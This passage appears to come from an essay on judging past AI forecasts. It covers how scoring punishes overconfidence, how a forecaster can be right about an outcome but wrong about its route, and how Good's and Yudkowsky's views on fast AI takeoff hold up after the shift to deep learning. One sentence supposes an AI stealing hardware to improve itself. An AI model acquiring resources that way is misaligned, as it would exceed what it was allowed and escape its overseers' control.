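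The scoring rule penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who says 99% instead of 90% gains only 0.14 bits if the event happens but loses 3.3 bits if it does not. Saying 99% therefore gives a better average score only if such forecasts are wrong less than about 4% of the time. Ngo and Garfinkel can both be right, because someone may be unusually good at finding important questions and still give poor odds on the answers.

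### Wrong about the route

A forecaster can correctly predict an outcome but be wrong about how it will happen. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and hoped to produce one with beryllium. Beryllium did not work, but uranium did, and physicists built the first reactor in 1942.

How much a mistake about the route to AI should matter depends on whether the argument for the outcome relied on that route. Suppose a writer in 2008 gave an 80% chance that AI would start as a self-rewriting program and a 20% chance that it would start another way. If the writer thought a fast takeoff was 62% likely on either route, the estimate should stay at 62% after learning that AI came from large neural networks. But if the writer thought a fast takeoff was 70% likely with a self-rewriting program and 30% likely otherwise, the overall estimate was also 62%, and it should now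 fall to 30%.

Good's argument holds up fairly well despite the shift to deep learning, because it requires only that machines become able to design better machines. Yudkowsky's expectation of a single winner holds up less well, because he imagined a project that needed few resources and could keep its discoveries to itself. His mistake about computing power also weakens his case for a takeoff within hours, since an AI that needs more hardware has to buy, build or steal it. The mistake matters less if the AI can improve itself greatly using the computers its developer already owns.

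Yudkowsky used the difference between people and chimpanzees to argue both that AI needed little computing power and that it would pass quickly through the human range of intelligence. That reasoning was wrong about computing power, so it deserves less trust on speed, even though a fast takeoff could still happen if AI needs a lot of computing power.
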